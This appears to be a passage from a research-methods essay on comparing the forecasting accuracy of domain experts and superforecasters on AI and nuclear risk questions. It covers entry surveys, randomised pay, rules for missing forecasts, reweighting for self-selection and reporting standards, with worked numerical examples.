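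The nuclear study consisted of two surveys because Karger wanted to avoid the dropout that a four-month tournament had caused. This seems to have worked, since nearly everyone who completed the first survey also completed the second. Of the people who qualified, 64% of the experts and 71% of the superforecasters completed both surveys, while 49% of the experts and 81% of the superforecasters finished the XPT. The comparison is rough because some people who qualified for the nuclear surveys may never have started them.

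Shorter studies leave out most of the debate between participants. Karger thought this was a small loss because people in the XPT had barely changed their minds. A possible compromise is the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing anonymous feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a version that uses generative AI to help participants reach a consensus, which might shorten the process and reduce dropout. But in an accuracy comparison, the AI's summaries could influence both groups' forecasts and hide a difference between them.

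### Ask for a few forecasts at entry

Researchers can learn more about the people who don't take part by asking everyone for a few forecasts before the study begins. Three or four questions that will resolve within months, plus one about AI risk, would take perhaps ten minutes. The answers would show whether the people who joined were more worried about AI than those who declined or failed the screening and, once the questions resolved, whether they were more accurate.

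The XPT's organisers collected some of this information. Their first sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, from psychologist Phil Tetlock's research team, had space only for an email address. A longer application survey followed, with questions about existential risk and some forecasts that could help applicants win a prize.

No analysis of those answers seems to have been published. If FRI still has them, it could compare the 80 experts who took part with the roughly 420 other applicants. With groups of these sizes, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in accuracy or concern about risk.

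Experts in the nuclear study gave details of their education and experience when they registered. If the registration form had also included one forecasting question, Williams and colleagues could have compared the forecasts of the 110 experts who completed the first survey with those of the 61 who qualified but didn't complete it.

People can also drop out if entry tests are too long. In the 2018 geopolitical tournament, 1,939 volunteers on one research team took tests that lasted 51 minutes on average, but only 559 went on to forecast. The 1,380 who never forecast were similar to those who did in mean age (42.9 versus 43.1) and share of women (18.7% versus 16.1%). This is mildly reassuring, but the test results are more useful because they measure traits related to forecasting skill.

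A question about AI risk also reveals what the study is about, which might put sceptics off. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing the question with others on different subjects. They should also tell applicants that their forecasts won't affect whether they get a place, or some will write what they think the organisers want to read.

People who ignore the invitation won't answer entry questions either. Researchers could choose 100 of them at random and offer each $100 for a two-minute survey. Suppose 140 of 2,000 invited experts join a study and give AI catastrophe an average probability of 12%. If 60 of the 100 nonrespondents take the offer and average 8%, the estimate for the whole list is

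0.07 × 12% + 0.93 × 8% = 8.3%

The extra survey would cost $6,000 in fees. It would lack answers from 40 people in the sample, whose views might differ from those of the 60 who replied.

### Randomise pay or paid hours

Williams and colleagues offered experts and superforecasters the same terms. Anyone who completed both surveys got $250, plus $50 for each reported hour beyond five, up to ten extra hours. Both groups could also win prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. Even so, the median superforecaster spent about 13 hours on the surveys and the median expert about 7.5.

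Offering the same pay doesn't guarantee equal effort. ONN's *Can We Predict the Next Crisis?*, a webinar summary, reports panellists' view that superforecasters' incentives differ from experts' because superforecasters typically earn rewards for accuracy.

To find out how much effort matters, researchers could split each group at random and pay one half for five hours of work and the other half for ten. Random assignment gives both halves about the same mix of skill, so any difference in their scores, apart from chance, must come from the offer. Comparing diligent volunteers with casual ones would confuse effort with skill, because the diligent ones may also be more skilled.

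Suppose the experts whom the researchers pay for five hours work six on average and have a mean Brier score of 0.200, while those paid for ten work nine and score 0.188. The benefit of an extra hour is then

(0.200 − 0.188) / (9 − 6) = 0.004

If the same figure applied to the nuclear study, the 5.5-hour difference between its groups would be worth about 0.022.

The comparison must include everyone in each half, even those who ignored the offer. Removing people who were offered ten hours but worked only five would reintroduce self-selection. The researchers should also run the experiment separately in each group, since an hour of reading may help a superforecaster who is new to AI more than a specialist who already knows the facts.

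The estimate of 0.004 per hour is right only if the offer affects accuracy solely by changing how many hours people work. FRI's experiment on Prolific suggests that rewards may also make people concentrate harder, in which case 0.004 would overstate the effect of an hour of work.

The biggest weakness is the number of people required. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, about the size FRI found on Prolific. With the XPT's 80 experts split into two groups of 40, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.63 standard deviations or larger. With LEAP's 339 experts, that minimum would fall to 0.30.

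A panel with monthly surveys can make better use of a small group. The organisers could randomly choose who gets the higher offer each month, then compare each person's scores in higher-paid and lower-paid months. Differences in general skill cancel out because each person is compared with themselves. But habits formed in a higher-paid month may carry over to the next, and some people will resent a pay cut.

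Researchers can randomise what they offer people or ask them to do, but not traits people already have, such as AI expertise. In the 2018 tournament, the organisers randomly assigned volunteers to rival research teams, so no team could win by recruiting better forecasters.

### Use the same questions and deadlines

Everyone should answer a common set of questions over the same period. In the first nuclear survey, all participants answered questions on 14 general topics, chose one regional conflict that suited their expertise, and usually got a second at random. So many chose Russia and NATO that the team soon stopped assigning that conflict at random. This design works for collecting opinions, but a comparison of accuracy should rely mainly on the general topics, because the regional scores would partly reflect which conflicts each group picked.

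Compulsory questions can drive busy people away, especially when they know little about the subject. LEAP keeps its surveys to five or six questions, which limits this problem.

The website should log when people visit, how often they revise their forecasts and how long they stay. Participants should report their hours too, because the log will miss reading done elsewhere. Williams and colleagues based part of their payments on self-reported hours, which gave people a reason to round up. If reported hours far exceed logged hours in only one group, researchers should look into why.

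### Score everyone who enrolled

Before any answers are known, the researchers should decide how to score missing forecasts, then apply the rule to everyone who enrolled. The choice can change which group wins. Suppose experts answer 60% of the questions and average 0.16 on them, while superforecasters answer 90% and average 0.18:

| Rule for a missing forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Leader |
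|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.160 | 0.180 | Experts, by 0.020 |
| Score it as a forecast of 50% | 0.196 | 0.187 | Superforecasters, by 0.009 |
| Use the public's median forecast, which averages 0.20 | 0.176 | 0.182 | Experts, by 0.006 |

All three rules are defensible, so a team that chooses one after seeing the scores can choose who wins. Using the public's forecast makes some practical sense, since a client whose adviser doesn't answer could fall back on a cheap survey. But any such rule treats an expert who sensibly declines to guess the same as one who forgot to answer. The bounds described earlier show how much the result could change under other assumptions.

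Researchers should also compare forecasts made at about the same time. The first nuclear survey ran from March to May 2024, so important news could have reached only those who answered late. Researchers can match each expert's forecast with superforecasters' forecasts from the same week, but this discards unmatched forecasts and can leave very few people in a small study.

### Reweight by the chance of taking part

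If some kinds of people are less likely to join, researchers can give more weight to the ones who do. When one person in 25 from a group takes part, each participant from that group gets a weight of 25, because they represent 25 people on the list.

Suppose a list contains 1,000 academics, who would average a Brier score of 0.20, and 1,000 industry researchers, who would average 0.14. The true average is 0.17. If 20% of the academics and 4% of the industry researchers join, the study has 200 academics and 40 industry researchers, and their unweighted average is 0.19. With weights of 5 for academics and 25 for industry researchers, it becomes

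(200 × 5 × 0.20 + 40 × 25 × 0.14) / 2,000 = 0.17

The correction is exact because workplace is the only thing that affects who joins. The weights make the average noisier, so 240 participants provide about as much precision as 133 equally weighted ones.

Now suppose half the researchers in each workplace follow language models closely and are three times as likely to join as the rest. They would average 0.15 in academia and 0.09 in industry, while the others would average 0.25 and 0.19. The averages for academia and industry are still 0.20 and 0.14, and the response rates are still 20% and 4%. But three quarters of the participants now follow language models closely, so the participating academics average 0.175 and the participating industry researchers 0.115:

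| What affects joining | Unweighted average | Reweighted average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace only | 0.190 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Workplace and following language models | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.170 |

In the second case, reweighting makes the result worse. The sample had too few industry researchers, which made the experts look less accurate, and too many people who follow language models, which made the experts look more accurate. These two errors nearly cancelled out, but the weights removed only one of them.

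If the researchers had asked everyone on the list how closely they followed language models, they could have corrected both errors. Asking such questions at entry is therefore more useful than asking more demographic questions, though it still won't cover everything that affects both who joins and how accurate they are.

Different results may need different weights. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the XPT between near-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Adjusting for the number of worried experts could therefore substantially change the group's average estimate of extinction risk while barely changing its accuracy score. This may not hold for the four AI questions.

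### Is effort part of forecasting skill?

Some people would object that equalising effort removes part of what makes superforecasters useful. They spent more time than experts on both LEAP and the nuclear study, and the mostly superforecaster group did the same in FRI's adversarial collaboration. If they reliably work harder, a client who hires them benefits from that extra work.

The objection has some merit. Atanasov and Himmelstein use "talent" to mean consistently demonstrated forecasting skill and do not assume that it is mostly inborn. By that definition, someone who forecasts well because she checks the news every morning is skilled. It would be odd to call her less skilled because a rival could have done the same but didn't.

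Experts may spend less time on forecasts because of their jobs, so their effort in a study is weak evidence of how hard they would work as paid advisers. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that researchers generally compare forecasters with peers recruited in similar ways and placed in equivalent conditions. An AI researcher who answers a survey between meetings and a retired superforecaster with a free afternoon are not forecasting under equivalent conditions.

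Randomising pay can help to explain why experts put in fewer hours than superforecasters. If a higher fee raised the experts' hours to the superforecasters' level, the original difference would mostly reflect the price of their time. If their hours barely changed, the objection would be stronger, though some experts may have no spare time, whatever the fee.

Suppose superforecasters who work 13 hours average a score of 0.165 and experts who work 7.5 hours average 0.180, where lower is better. If each extra hour lowers the experts' score by 0.004, they would average 0.158 after 13 hours. Superforecasters would lead by 0.015 with the hours each group worked, but experts would lead by 0.007 with equal time. The second figure is less certain because each extra hour probably helps less as people work longer.

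### Measuring skill or choosing an adviser

Both results are correct, but they serve different purposes. A psychologist studying which group forecasts better needs to compare them under equal conditions, while a government office choosing an adviser needs to know what forecasts each group will produce on the terms the office can offer.

| Part of the design | To learn who has more skill | To decide whom to consult |
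|---|---|---|
| Hours | Equalise them, or randomise them and adjust | Let people work as they would on the job |
| Pay | Offer enough to offset what each group gives up | Offer what the job would pay |
| People | Weight participants to match the full list | Recruit people who would accept the job |
| Missing forecasts | Estimate what people would have said | Score whatever the client would use instead |

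Self-selection matters less to the office if the same people would volunteer for the real job, because it has no use for forecasts from people who would never agree to advise it. But an office that plans to employ experts full-time shouldn't rely on a study of people who spent only 44 minutes a month on the task.

Cost also matters to the office. LEAP pays experts twice as much per survey as it pays superforecasters, so the same budget covers one expert or two superforecasters. A practical study could recruit as many people from each group as an equal budget allows, then score each group's median forecast.

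Atanasov and Himmelstein say their findings are more useful to people organising tournaments than to forecasters trying to improve, because the evidence is correlational. Similarly, an office can choose superforecasters because they tend to be accurate, even if it doesn't know how much of that accuracy comes from effort, but it needs to know this before it pays its existing experts to work longer.

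The office might also do best by hiring both experts and superforecasters. ONN's panellists thought that combining expert insight with superforecasters' calibration tends to produce the most robust policy guidance. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people from both groups to mixed or separate teams and give every team the same hours and budget.

### What a study should report

For each group, a report comparing accuracy should include:

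- the list used for recruitment and the number of people who were invited, accepted, qualified, started and finished;
- entry forecasts and risk views, with results for people who joined, declined, failed the screening or dropped out;
- all fees and prizes, and whether their size was randomised;
- median hours, how they were measured, and the number of updates;
- the number of people who answered each question and when they answered;
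- the rule for missing forecasts, the date it was set, and results under at least one other rule;
- accuracy with and without weights, and the traits used to calculate them;
- whether the comparison is meant to measure skill or help someone choose an adviser.
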